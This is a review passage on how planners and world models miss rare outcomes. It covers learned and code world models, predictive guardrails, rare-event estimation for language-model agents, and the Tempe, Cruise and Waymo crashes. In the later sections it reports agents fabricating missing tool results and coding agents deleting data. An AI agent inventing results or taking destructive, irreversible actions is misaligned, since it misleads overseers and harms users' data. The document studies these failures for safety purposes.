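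The alternative continuations contributed less than the main results suggest. On the wide-zone arm task, CoLaP without continuations scores 66.5% in the main results but 89.5% in the researchers' breakdown by component. The researchers describe both versions as using eight futures, but the lower scores match their results for 32 futures to the decimal on all four tasks where both exist. With eight futures, adding the continuations raised the four-task average only from 88.9% to 91.4%. They helped more when the agent had something to find out. In a test of the locked-door task with a perfect simulator, they raised success from 59% to 87%, and the share of runs in which the agent went to look at the switch rose from 0% to 73.5%.

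The tasks with the block, the pusher and the cube show where better treatment of risk can't help. On the first pit task, the original planner succeeded in 37.5% of runs and CoLaP in 13.5%. The safe route starts by moving away from the goal, and CoLaP looks only five steps ahead, so it seldom completed the detour. The original planner pushed the block straight across and sometimes succeeded by luck. Even with the pit switched off, the single-future version with the time score succeeded in only 19.5% of runs. Chowdhury and colleagues don't count falls on this task, so CoLaP may have dropped fewer blocks even though it delivered fewer.

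The cube task is an example of lost capacity. The robot arm fills most of the image, and the model's 192 numbers barely change when the cube moves. An agent planning with those numbers can drop the cube, copy the arm position in the goal picture, and treat the task as complete.

### Why a 50% hazard is a weak test of rare ones

A typical crossing in these tasks failed half the time. The researchers also varied the chance of failure without retraining, but only between 25% and 75%. On the ice task, CoLaP's advantage over the single-future planner was 23 points when the chance of failure was 75%, 22 at 50% and 7.5 at 25%. These experiments are good evidence that averaging can hide a common accident, but they don't show that CoLaP would find a rare one, and there are several reasons to doubt that it would.

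If a hazard occurs in 1% of possible futures, a planner that samples eight futures will miss it 92% of the time. It would need about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing the hazard. CoLaP's success rate didn't improve beyond eight futures, and was slightly lower with 32 (87.9%) than with eight (91.4%), so nobody knows how well it would work with hundreds.

The sampling network may also never learn to produce the rare outcome. It trains by minimizing this quantity, known as the energy score:

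average distance from a sample to the real outcome − half the average distance between two samples

For the sidewalk robot with its 2-meter slide, the two terms can be worked out by hand:

| Probability of a slide | Score if samples never slide | Score if samples slide at the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0198 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.001998 |

Lower scores are better, and in principle the true rate always gives the lowest score. It halves the score when the probability is 0.5 but reduces it by only 0.1% when the probability is 0.001, a difference that ordinary training noise could easily hide.

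Moments when an accident could happen next were rare in the recordings, so Chowdhury and colleagues drew half of their network's training examples from them. They found these moments by looking up the agent's position in the simulator. This is sensible if the engineers already know where the ice is, but on a real street they would need a map of the hazards, much like the list of unsafe states that Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's method requires.

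Finally, CoLaP measures harm in lost time, and a fall can't lose more time than the rest of the run. If the chance of falling were 1%, the direct path in the ice example would take 10.4 steps on average, so an agent with perfect knowledge would still cross. The proof would also no longer guarantee any loss, because its figure of 0.2 steps rounds down to zero. Counting only lost time is reasonable when a fall only ends the attempt. If a fall destroyed the robot or hurt someone, the designer would have to add that harm to the score, and the loss from missing a 1% hazard could again be large.

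### Actions outside the training range

*Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) gives a clear example of a model that failed because its data did not cover the dangerous cases. The paper corrects an earlier version, which claimed that a model built around causes and effects reduced safety violations 36-fold compared with a small Transformer (the type of network used in language models).

In the original test, an action set one of ten variables to a chosen value, and some values were unsafe. The networks had trained on values between −1.5 and 1.5, but the unsafe values ran from 1.6 to 2.5. When Madapathi repeated the test, the Transformer's violation rate was 15.6%. The rate fell to 2.0% after the thresholds were changed to bring all the values inside the training range. To avoid the violations, a model only had to predict that setting a variable to 2 makes it 2, but the Transformer hadn't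 learned to do that for values outside its training range.

Two other conventional networks had no violations in either version, so missing data doesn't make every learned model fail. Networks differ in how they extend a pattern beyond their data, and the pattern here was very simple. The causal model's apparent success had no better basis, because it learned no links between the variables in any run, and Madapathi withdrew the 36-fold claim.

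The new experiments are harder. Actions affect the safety variable only through other variables, and the planner simulates each of six candidate actions three steps ahead, rejects those that look unsafe and does nothing if none are left. In the table, 0 means as few violations as a planner that uses the true equations, and 1 means as many as a planner that assumes actions have no effect:

| Model | 10 variables | 10 variables, new combinations of actions | 20 variables |
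|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network for each observed variable | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Best conventional network | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Separate network for each learned, compressed variable | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

The difference between 0.25 and 0.31 is within the noise, but the advantage for combinations that never occurred in training is more consistent. The last row shows a risk of compression. With ten variables, that model predicted a single step nearly as well as the conventional networks did, yet its planner committed about twice as many excess violations as the best of them. Its learned variables didn't correspond to the real ones, so when the planner simulated "set variable 3 to 1", the model changed something else as well.

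All the environments were small and artificial, and their equations had the form that best suits the separate-network model. Even so, no planner with a learned model came close to matching the planner with the true equations. Madapathi attributes the remaining gap to noisy observations and suggests adding safety margins.

### Looking for the failures in advance

If the data lack a hazard, engineers can try to add it. Wang and colleagues describe two methods. WAKER (2024) collects more data in the environments where the model's estimated error is largest, and ReSim (2025) supplements recordings of expert drivers with simulated bad driving, some of it dangerous. Video generators can now also produce rare scenes on request, but *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* points out that they don't provide a reliable probability for a generated collision.

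Adding accidents to the data can distort the probabilities that a planner needs. Suppose fast trips end in a slide 1% of the time, and an engineer puts 100 copies of every slide into the training data. Slides then make up about half of the fast trips, and a model trained on them will make the robot far too cautious. Chowdhury and colleagues avoided this by choosing extra examples based on where the agent was, regardless of whether it fell, which leaves the odds of a fall at each place unchanged.

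Engineers can also search a finished model for its worst predictions. *Where World Models Break* (Shi, Liang et al., 2026) does this with LeWorldModel, the same model that CoLaP uses, on a task that involves pushing a T-shaped block. Its method, BASINLENS, looks for starting conditions where the error is likely to be large, then changes one detail at a time around the worst cases it has found. With 12,016 possible starting conditions and a limit of 64 tests, BASINLENS found a severe prediction error in 54.7% of attempts, compared with 40.6% for a standard adaptive search and 10.9% for random testing. The difference between BASINLENS and the adaptive search could be due to chance.

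The figure for random testing implies that only about one starting condition in 550 produced such an error, so a model can have a good average score and still fail badly under a few conditions. Conditions next to the worst ones also had much larger errors than conditions elsewhere, so the failures weren't isolated.

Shi and colleagues measured how wrong the predictions were, not whether a planner would have done damage by relying on them. They make no claim about how often the bad conditions would occur in use. Their method compares the model with the simulator that supplied the task, so it can't find a hazard that is missing from both.

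## Experiments with world models supplied by language models

A language model can supply a world model without any recordings of the task, because the text it was trained on already describes how many games, programs and websites behave. In some experiments, the language model writes the rules of the world as a program, called a code world model, and an ordinary planner searches it. In others, the language model is itself the simulator and predicts in words what each action will do. Engineers can read and test a code world model, but it may contain only the rules that someone thought to describe. They cannot list what a text simulator leaves out, even though it will give a prediction for almost any action.

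### Writing the rules as a program

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, tested code world models on board games. The procedure has four steps:

1. The language model receives the written rules and a sample of games in which both sides moved at random.
2. It writes a program that lists the legal moves, works out the position after each move and decides who has won.
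3. A test replays the sample and compares the program's answers with the true game. The language model corrects any mistakes, and the test runs again.
4. Once the program gets every sampled move right, MCTS uses it to choose moves.

World models written by language models work well for familiar games. At Connect Four, MCTS using a program written by GPT-5.4-mini won 29 of 30 games against the same language model choosing moves directly. For tic-tac-toe, Aguilar Martín checked a program in all 5,478 positions that can occur and found no error that could affect play. In three less familiar games, the programs that passed the test were also right in nearly every position the planner visited.

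A missing rule can get past the test and still do damage only if it is rare in random games but matters in skilled ones. No rule tried in Connect Four met both conditions. Every rule that strongly affected skilled play also decided at least 12% of random games, and a sample of 40 games misses such a rule less than 1% of the time.

A small chess-like game on a 5-by-5 board was more suitable, because skilled players avoid early losses and their games last longer. Aguilar Martín added a rule that the side with more pieces wins if the game reaches 100 moves, counting both sides. The rule decided 2.5% of random games and, according to the paper, about half of skilled ones. (That second figure looks too high. The paper's own counts of skilled games that reach 100 moves at all are 43% in one test and 27.5% in another.)

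A program without this rule passed the test with 100% accuracy and agreed with the true game in at least 98% of the positions its planner visited. Yet its planner won only 40.4% of its games, counting draws as half, while a planner with the full rules won 49.5% against an equal opponent. The comparison covered 4,800 games, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Omitting the rule hardly affects the accuracy figure because the rule applies only to the final position of a long game, but that position determines who wins.

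These figures come from a program that Aguilar Martín wrote by hand so that the missing rule would be the only difference between the two sides. GPT-5.4-mini then wrote 20 programs from the incomplete rules. Nine passed the test, and these won 34.5% of their games. Their losses were probably larger because they also contained other mistakes. With complete rules, all 20 programs passed and won 47.1% of their games.

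### The danger law

Aguilar Martín summarizes the risk in a formula:

danger = cost in play × (1 − r)^N

Here r is the chance that the missing rule decides a random game, and N is the number of random games in the test. The second factor is the chance that the rule decides none of the test games, and its formula is the same as for a planner's samples. The loss in play is how much the win rate falls if the faulty program passes the test.

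In the chess-like game, the planner loses 9.1 percentage points if the error goes undetected, and r is 0.0253. A test of 40 games misses the rule 36% of the time, so the danger is 0.36 × 9.1, or 3.3 points. This is an average over many tests. The planner loses nothing when a test catches the error and the full 9.1 points when it doesn't.

Changing the move limit makes the rule more or less common in random games. With the cost held at 9.1 points, the law gives these values:

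| Random games decided by the rule | Danger, 20 test games | 40 test games | 80 test games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 5.6% | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2.5% | 5.4 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.1% | 7.2 | 5.8 | 3.7 |
| 0.67% | 8.0 | 7.0 | 5.3 |

The danger grows as the rule becomes rarer. The sidewalk robot showed the opposite pattern, because a rarer slide does less damage on average. Here, r describes random play, but the damage depends on skilled play. When Aguilar Martín raised the move limit from 30 to 100, the share of random games that reached it fell from 44% to 7%, while the share of skilled games that did so stayed between 18% and 28%, with no clear trend. The test can therefore become very unlikely to detect a rule that still affects the planner just as much.

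A larger test reduces the chance of a miss, but the number of games needed is roughly inversely proportional to r. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 180 random games when r is 2.5%, and 4.6 million when r is one in a million.

The law treats the drop in expected score as constant, which was roughly true in this game but may not be in others. Aguilar Martín also proves that, in any game, the expected score can't fall by more than the probability that the planner's search queries the program about something it gets wrong. Engineers could estimate that probability if they knew where the errors were, but before deployment they usually don't.

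### One skilled game among 2,000

A second game, Beacon, shows how much the choice of test games matters. Each player has a secret type, 0 or 1. On each of a player's eight turns, their type determines which of two moves is safe and which loses immediately. If both players survive, each guesses the other's type, which is easy because a single safe move reveals it.

Aguilar Martín wrote a program that is correct except that it names the wrong type in the final round. Two random players both survive only about once in 65,500 games, and none of the 2,000 random games in a test reached that round, so the program passed all 8,156 checks. It then lost all 1,200 games against a player with a correct program, whereas two correct programs always draw.

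Aguilar Martín then replaced one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a trusted planner that used the true rules. That planner has access to its own type, so it makes eight safe moves and always reaches the final round. The test now found four mistakes in 8,190 checks and rejected the program. The program under test did not choose the moves, which was important because a faulty program could have led the game away from its own errors.

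One game was enough only because skilled play always reaches Beacon's final round. If a missing rule came up in a quarter of skilled games, testing with one such game would miss it 75% of the time, and testing with ten would miss it about 6% of the time. Beacon was also built by hand to show that the problem can occur, and its designer had the true rules. A company modeling a warehouse does not have those rules, so it would need recordings of skilled workers or trial runs in the warehouse.

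A test can also miss an error because it does not check the relevant part of the program. GPT-5.4 wrote a program for a version of tic-tac-toe where neither player can see the center square, without being told about the hidden square. The program predicted every move correctly, so it scored 100% on the usual test. But its account of what a player could see was right only 2% of the time.

### What examples can teach

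In the chess-like game, the language models did not learn a missing rule from examples of it in action. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini each received 54 real examples and up to 12 rounds of correction, and neither worked out the rule. Aguilar Martín noticed that the correction messages had not shown the right answers, fixed this and ran 12 more attempts. None of the 12 programs included the rule, although nine got nearly everything else right. Adding the rule to the written description worked at once.

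The August 2026 sequel, *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, moves from board games to simple physical tasks. In one, a cart on a track can earn a small reward on the left or a large one on the right, but a wall blocks the way to the large one. If the program leaves out the wall, it predicts that the cart will roll straight through. The planner therefore drives the cart right, and the cart stays pinned against the wall in every run, losing nearly all the reward it could have earned by going left.

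Between 0.24% and 32% of random test runs touched the wall, depending on its position. The planner's loss was about the same at every position, as the danger law assumes. Another task used a flat surface with two patches that stop anything entering them. A planner that didn't know about the patches earned less than random movement in all 100 paired comparisons.

The remedy that worked for Beacon would not reveal the wall missing from the cart's program, because a trusted planner that knows about the wall goes left and never touches it. To find this error, engineers would have to let the planner that uses the faulty program drive a real or accurately simulated cart. A thorough test therefore needs both situations that a good planner reaches and those that the planner under test reaches.

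The language model learned much more from examples in these tasks, at least when the rule was simple. For the cart and a pendulum with a stop, a single number gives the obstacle's position. When the data contained at least one contact, models from the GPT-5 family wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. When the data contained no contacts, the program left out the obstacle, passed the test and led the planner into the obstacle.

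The models did not recover a single two-dimensional region in 156 attempts. They usually wrote a one-dimensional limit instead, as if a round patch of ice covered everything beyond a straight line. The data were often sufficient to find the region, since a three-line curve-fitting program that assumed a circle found the right one in 12 of 20 samples, and in all 20 when the contacts were spread more widely around the edge. The difficulty was in working out which kind of rule to fit. When the language model was given the region's shape and location, with only one number withheld, it found that number in all 20 attempts.

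Newer language models may well be better at this. A model may guess a rule from general knowledge, but it cannot learn the rule from data in which the rule never appears.

### Predicting results in words

Nobody can write down the rules of the whole internet, so agents that use websites and computers need a more flexible simulator. WebDreamer, the system in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024), asks a language model to predict the result of each of several possible actions on a web page, then uses the predictions to choose an action. On three benchmarks, it did substantially better than agents that act without looking ahead. Its results were also competitive with those of a tree search that tries actions on the live site, and it was four to five times as efficient. Such a search has to undo each action before trying the next, which real websites often don't allow.

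*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) presents language models trained specifically as simulators, using more than 10 million recorded interactions. They cover seven settings, including web search, phone apps and the command line. On the team's own benchmark, the larger model scored 58.7 out of 100, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. A judge rates each prediction against the real result for format, consistency, realism, completeness and factual accuracy, so the scores measure quality rather than the percentage of correct predictions. Factual accuracy was the weakest of the five. Web search was the hardest setting, with a best score of 37.8.

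The Qwen team found that training in the simulator improved agents' performance. Practice in 4,000 simulated office-style environments raised an agent's score on one benchmark from 47.9 to 55.0. The simulator can also produce tool errors and incomplete answers on request, so an agent meets many more of them than in ordinary use. Search agents trained this way scored 50.3%, compared with 45.6% for agents trained with a live search engine. A wrong prediction matters less in training, where it affects one example among thousands, than when an agent relies on predictions to approve its actions, where a single mistake may lead it to carry out a harmful one.

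### Using predictions to approve actions

A predictive guardrail checks an action before the agent carries it out. The agent proposes the action, the simulator describes the likely result, and a further check compares that description with a list of safety rules. *SafePred* (2026) reports that such a guardrail improved safety and task success when it ran on the most capable models. The guardrail's failures came from weak reasoning by the simulator and from gaps in the safety rules.

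Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared three arrangements: an agent with no predictions, one that could ask for a prediction and then do as it liked, and one whose actions the guardrail could block. For digital office tasks, the table gives a score out of 100 for staying within the rules. For simulated household tasks, it gives the percentage of runs that were confirmed as both successful and safe:

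| Agent's model | Office, none | Office, optional | Office, blocking | Household, none | Household, optional | Household, blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

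Blocking made all four agents safer in the office tasks, though task completion fell by 8 points for GLM and 5 points for GPT. In the household tasks, it helped Gemini a lot, hurt GLM and made little difference to the other two. Agents with blocking also processed about six times as much text as agents without predictions in the office tasks, and about three times as much in the household tasks.

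Optional predictions had small and inconsistent effects, partly because the agents seldom requested them. GPT never requested one in the household tasks, yet its rate of safe success fell from 27.5% to 22%. The content of the predictions can't have caused that drop, so differences of five or six points in the household results may mean little.

The gains from blocking did not depend on accurate predictions. When Zhao and colleagues replaced Qwen's predictions in the office tasks with irrelevant text, its safety score rose by another 3.5 points, while task completion fell by 10.5. When they inverted the predictions, safety reached 90.1 and completion dropped to 13.7. An agent that keeps getting blocked breaks few rules because it does very little. A guardrail's safety score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much work the agent completed.

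Better predictions of single steps may not help much either. The researchers also tried each of Qwen's proposed actions in a separate copy of the environment and used the real result in place of a prediction. Safety was 84.7, almost the same as with ordinary predictions. A single step can be harmless and still lead to trouble several steps later. The simulators were also weakest beyond the first step, where several recognized far fewer risky actions.

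Overall accuracy hid this weakness because most actions are safe. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a simulator that always predicts safety is 95% accurate even though it misses all five.

### The usual setup and a single outcome

Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues studied how two text simulators for the command line go wrong in *False Prophets* (2026). One kind of error comes from assuming that a machine has the usual configuration. In their main illustration, a cleanup command deletes files from a folder whose location is stored in a setting. The setting normally exists on automated build servers, so the simulator predicts a harmless cleanup. On the agent's machine the setting is missing, and the command deletes system files. In an actual test, both simulators reported a working network connection on a machine that had no such connection.

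This is close to most-likely-outcome determinization. The simulator fills in unknown details with typical values, which are correct for most machines but not for unusual ones. Here, though, the uncertainty is about the machine's current state, and the agent could often remove it by checking whether the setting exists before asking for a prediction.

The other error is to give one result for a program that can have several. When three processes run at once, the output may depend on which finishes first. A simulator that describes one order gives no sign that others are possible. Chowdhury and colleagues found a similar fault in planners that predict a single future image, but those predictions were averages that matched no real outcome. A text simulator describes an outcome that could happen, so its error may be harder to notice.

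Imgrund and colleagues also found that both simulators were biased toward predicting success. The larger one correctly predicted the final status of 97% of the programs that finished normally, but only 31% of those that ended in an error. The 700 test scripts were written to provoke mistakes, and only 13 ended in an error, so these rates do not estimate how often the simulators fail in ordinary work. The bias still matters for safety, because a guardrail is useful only when it predicts that something will go wrong.

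The researchers recommend giving the simulator more facts about the machine, querying it several times to see whether its answers differ, and limiting the time and memory that a program can use. Repeated queries help only if the answers vary where the simulator lacks information. If it always predicts as though the setting exists, ten answers will agree and all be wrong. When Imgrund and colleagues wrote, they knew of no publicly available agent that relied on a world model, so these errors were still a risk for future systems.

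### Noticing that a step has failed

Most language-model agents act, read the result and decide what to do next, without simulating their actions first. This is a form of replanning, and it works only if the agent notices that something has gone wrong and can think of another way to reach the goal.

*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested the second ability. Agents had to solve problems by combining functions from a collection of more than 4,000. Some functions stopped working during the task, but another solution always remained. The agents struggled to form and carry out backup plans.

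Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested both abilities by making an agent's tools fail at a chosen moment. Agents treated an explicit error message as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. The lower figure overstates how often agents detected wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which nothing was wrong. If false alarms were equally common in the trials with wrong values, agents detected about 44% of those values.

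Recovery is harder to measure because agents are inconsistent even when nothing fails. When an agent repeated a task without any fault, the final states matched in just 63.3% of cases. Removing a tool was the one fault that clearly pushed the recovery rate below that level, to 39.9%. Kraishan could not distinguish the effects of timeouts, changed data formats and corrupted values from normal variation. Some agents also got stuck, and with certain faults up to 22.2% of trials included at least three consecutive calls to the same tool.

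Some agents go further and invent the missing result. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that agents sometimes do this even when they can see the error message. If a tool cuts its output short without reporting an error, asking the agent to reflect on its mistakes is unlikely to help, because it has no message to reflect on. The paper proposes a separate monitor that checks the agent's decisions against what the tools returned.

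All these tests begin after a step has failed, which is too late if the step was irreversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026) defines an irreversible action as one that nothing can compensate for at a reasonable cost, such as settling a payment or deleting the only copy of some data. An agent can always remove a mistaken belief from its working text, but that does not restore a deleted file. Real cases of coding agents deleting data come from deployed systems.

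Designers can prepare for failed steps, and *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that do this. When SagaLLM builds a plan, it prepares a compensating action for each step, such as canceling a booking, and runs these actions in reverse order if the plan fails. STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions so that a separate agent can undo them. *POLAR* gives each action a degree of reversibility, since many actions can be undone only partly or with some loss. These arrangements resemble a reduced model that allows for an exception, because the plan already includes a response to failure. But that response starts only when a person or program detects the failure, and a wrong but plausible value may never trigger it.

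### Estimating how often an agent fails

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent can handle the same request safely many times and then do something destructive. The simplest way to estimate the risk is to run the agent repeatedly and count the failures. If a failure happens once in 10 million runs, a tester needs about 30 million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, from September 2026, applies importance sampling to this problem, with an altered copy of the language model producing the extra failures:

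1. The researchers define the failure with a yes-or-no test on a finished run, such as "the agent gained extra permissions and then deleted data".
2. They choose a signal that tends to rise as a run gets closer to the failure, such as the probability of issuing a delete command.
3. They adjust the copy's internal weights to raise this signal, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model's behavior.
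4. They sample runs from the copy and correct for the extra failures with the usual weights.

The researchers tested the method on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, using two small models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For the rarest events in one group, with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the computation needed to train the copy. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, about 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 16 of the true value, which is rough but good enough to tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk. The researchers could only use events whose true probability they could check independently, such as the appearance of particular words, so the tests don't show how well the method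 works for a complicated failure by a large agent.

This method requires access to the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for most leading commercial models. It also requires a signal that covers every important route to the failure (for example, overwriting data as well as deleting it). Otherwise the estimate can be much too low, as in the earlier example of ice and oil.

Other methods need less preparation. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model. Its method pauses partway through and gives more of the remaining computation to the unfinished outputs that look most likely to end in failure, much like splitting in tree search. This requires no training, but it uses the model's internal activity to decide which outputs look dangerous. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model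 Output Distributions* (2026), estimates from 1,000 importance samples usually matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples on a benchmark of harmful requests.

Searching for a request that makes the model misbehave can produce an example of a failure, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding one failure does not show how probable it is. A developer needs the example to fix the fault, and the probability to decide whether the risk is acceptable across a billion runs.

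The September method holds the request fixed and measures only the risk that comes from the model's random choices. Suppose it estimates a one-in-a-billion chance that a cleanup agent issues a destructive command. If one machine in a thousand lacks the setting that specifies which folder to clean, an ordinary command will delete the wrong files on that machine. The estimate would not include those losses unless the researchers also varied the machines.

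## What accidents and incidents in deployed systems show

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers knew what the planner's model left out, often because they had removed it themselves. After a real accident, investigators have to work this out from recorded data, and they usually find other causes too. The important questions in each case are what the system's model left out, whether its designers chose to leave it out, whether the omission caused the harm, and what changed afterward.

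### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian away from the crosswalk

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), explains in unusual detail how the software predicted the paths of other road users.

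The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away. What failed was the prediction of where she would go. For each object it detected, the software went through these steps:

1. It classified the object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other".
2. It assigned a goal typical of that class. For example, a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally continue along the lane.
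3. It combined the goal with the object's earlier positions to generate several possible paths.
4. If one of those paths crossed the car's own, it changed the car's plan.

Objects classed as "other" had no goal, so the software assumed that they would stay where they were. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either. The software could still predict that they would cross, based on their movement, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored all its earlier positions. Here is what that did in Tempe:

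| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
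| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software changed the woman's class, it had almost nothing from which to predict her path, because a single position doesn't show which way something is moving. When it kept a class long enough to make a prediction, it predicted that she would move along the left lane, because vehicles and bicycles usually do. It never classified her as a pedestrian, so it never used the one rule that could have predicted her crossing.

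The software recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. After that second, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. It was designed to respond in that situation by sounding a warning and slowing the car gradually, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

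The bad prediction probably mattered more than the delay. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 meters per second squared and limited how quickly it could build up. Under those limits, a car traveling at 44 mph needs about 41 meters to stop, which is 2.1 seconds of driving at that speed. A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before the impact would have left just enough time to stop. If the software had started braking 1.2 seconds before the impact, under the same limits, the car would still have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph.

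Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, and operator training included motorized dummies that stepped into the road. Uber knew about the hazard and relied on the operator to handle it. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did among the contributing factors.

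Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. In simulations by Volvo, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing center, got broadly similar results with a real car and a dummy. So the crash depended on the failure of other safeguards as well as on the prediction error.

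Afterward, Uber changed its software to include crossing the road as a possible goal for pedestrians away from crosswalks, to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and to remove the one-second delay. Uber then replayed the crash data with newer software, which recognized the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The replay resembles the test for a blind spot, which is to restore the missing outcome and plan again. However, the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that the newer software contained other changes. The software also classified the pedestrian correctly, so the replay doesn't show how much the new goal contributed.

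### Cruise, 2023: two omissions in one crash

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then drove off again with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) released a redacted technical review by the engineering firm Exponent, together with a law firm's report on how the company had dealt with regulators. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the two into a single timeline:

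| Seconds before the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 4.8 | The paths that the software predicts for the Nissan and the pedestrian could lead to a collision |
| 2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| 0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, at the last moment when braking could avoid contact |
| 0.25 | The Cruise car sends its first command to brake |

The software checked whether the Nissan or the pedestrian would get in the Cruise car's way, but not whether they might collide with each other. Exponent called the failure to anticipate that the pedestrian might enter the lane a contributing factor, but concluded that the crash might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted when the Nissan hit her. Yet Exponent also calculated that the car could have avoided the crash by braking as late as two seconds after the Nissan hit her, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion.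 Most human drivers could not have braked in time, because they typically need two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. A computer can react well within two seconds, and Koopman concludes that the car could have stopped in time.

Koopman also points out that the car had earlier accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane. Its learned model predicted that she would be out of the way by the time the car arrived. The prediction was correct, but the extra speed left less room to respond to anything the model had not predicted.

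The dragging had a different cause. After a collision, the software could either keep the car stopped or pull over to the outermost lane. It had lost track of the pedestrian's exact position, misclassified the collision as a side impact, and made the car pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map kept the software from detecting this. The car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping. It finally stopped only because a wheel was slipping against the pedestrian's body, and it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

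In this second stage, the correct response was available, but the software did not allow for the possibility that its diagnosis was wrong. Suppose that pulling over would save other drivers five minutes, and that moving with someone under the car is as bad as losing 100,000 minutes. Pulling over is then the wrong choice if there is more than a 1 in 20,000 chance that someone is there. Waiting would also have caused little delay, because remote staff connected to the car within about five seconds, and some could see and hear what had happened.

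The link between omission and harm is clearer for the dragging than for the first impact. Exponent says that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on. Pulling over was a deliberate policy, unlike the wrong diagnosis and the map error. Koopman suggests that criticism of stalled robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged the policy.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, partly because, according to the DMV, Cruise had not disclosed the dragging. Cruise also recalled the software in 950 cars. The *ODI Resume* (2025) from NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, reports Cruise's statement that a car with the new software would have stayed where it was. The recall dealt only with what the car does after a collision, so it did not address the failure to anticipate a collision between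 other road users. Cruise has since ceased operations.

### Waymo, 2026: repeated failures, unknown cause

On November 11, 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (Campbell, 2026) describes one car also trying to get past a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic.

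Several faults could explain the behavior described in the news reports. The sensors may have missed the cones, or the map may have shown a closed lane as open. The car may have detected the closure and still planned a route through it. Overtaking a slow vehicle is usually sensible, so a planner that treated the patrol car as ordinary slow traffic would have tried to pass. Each fault needs a different repair, and nobody outside the company can tell which of them was a blind spot without the cars' internal records.

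A single wrong turn into a construction zone could be a fluke, but several suggest a gap in how the software handles such zones. Roadworks are also routine on freeways, so this looks more like the jaywalking case in Tempe than a freak event.

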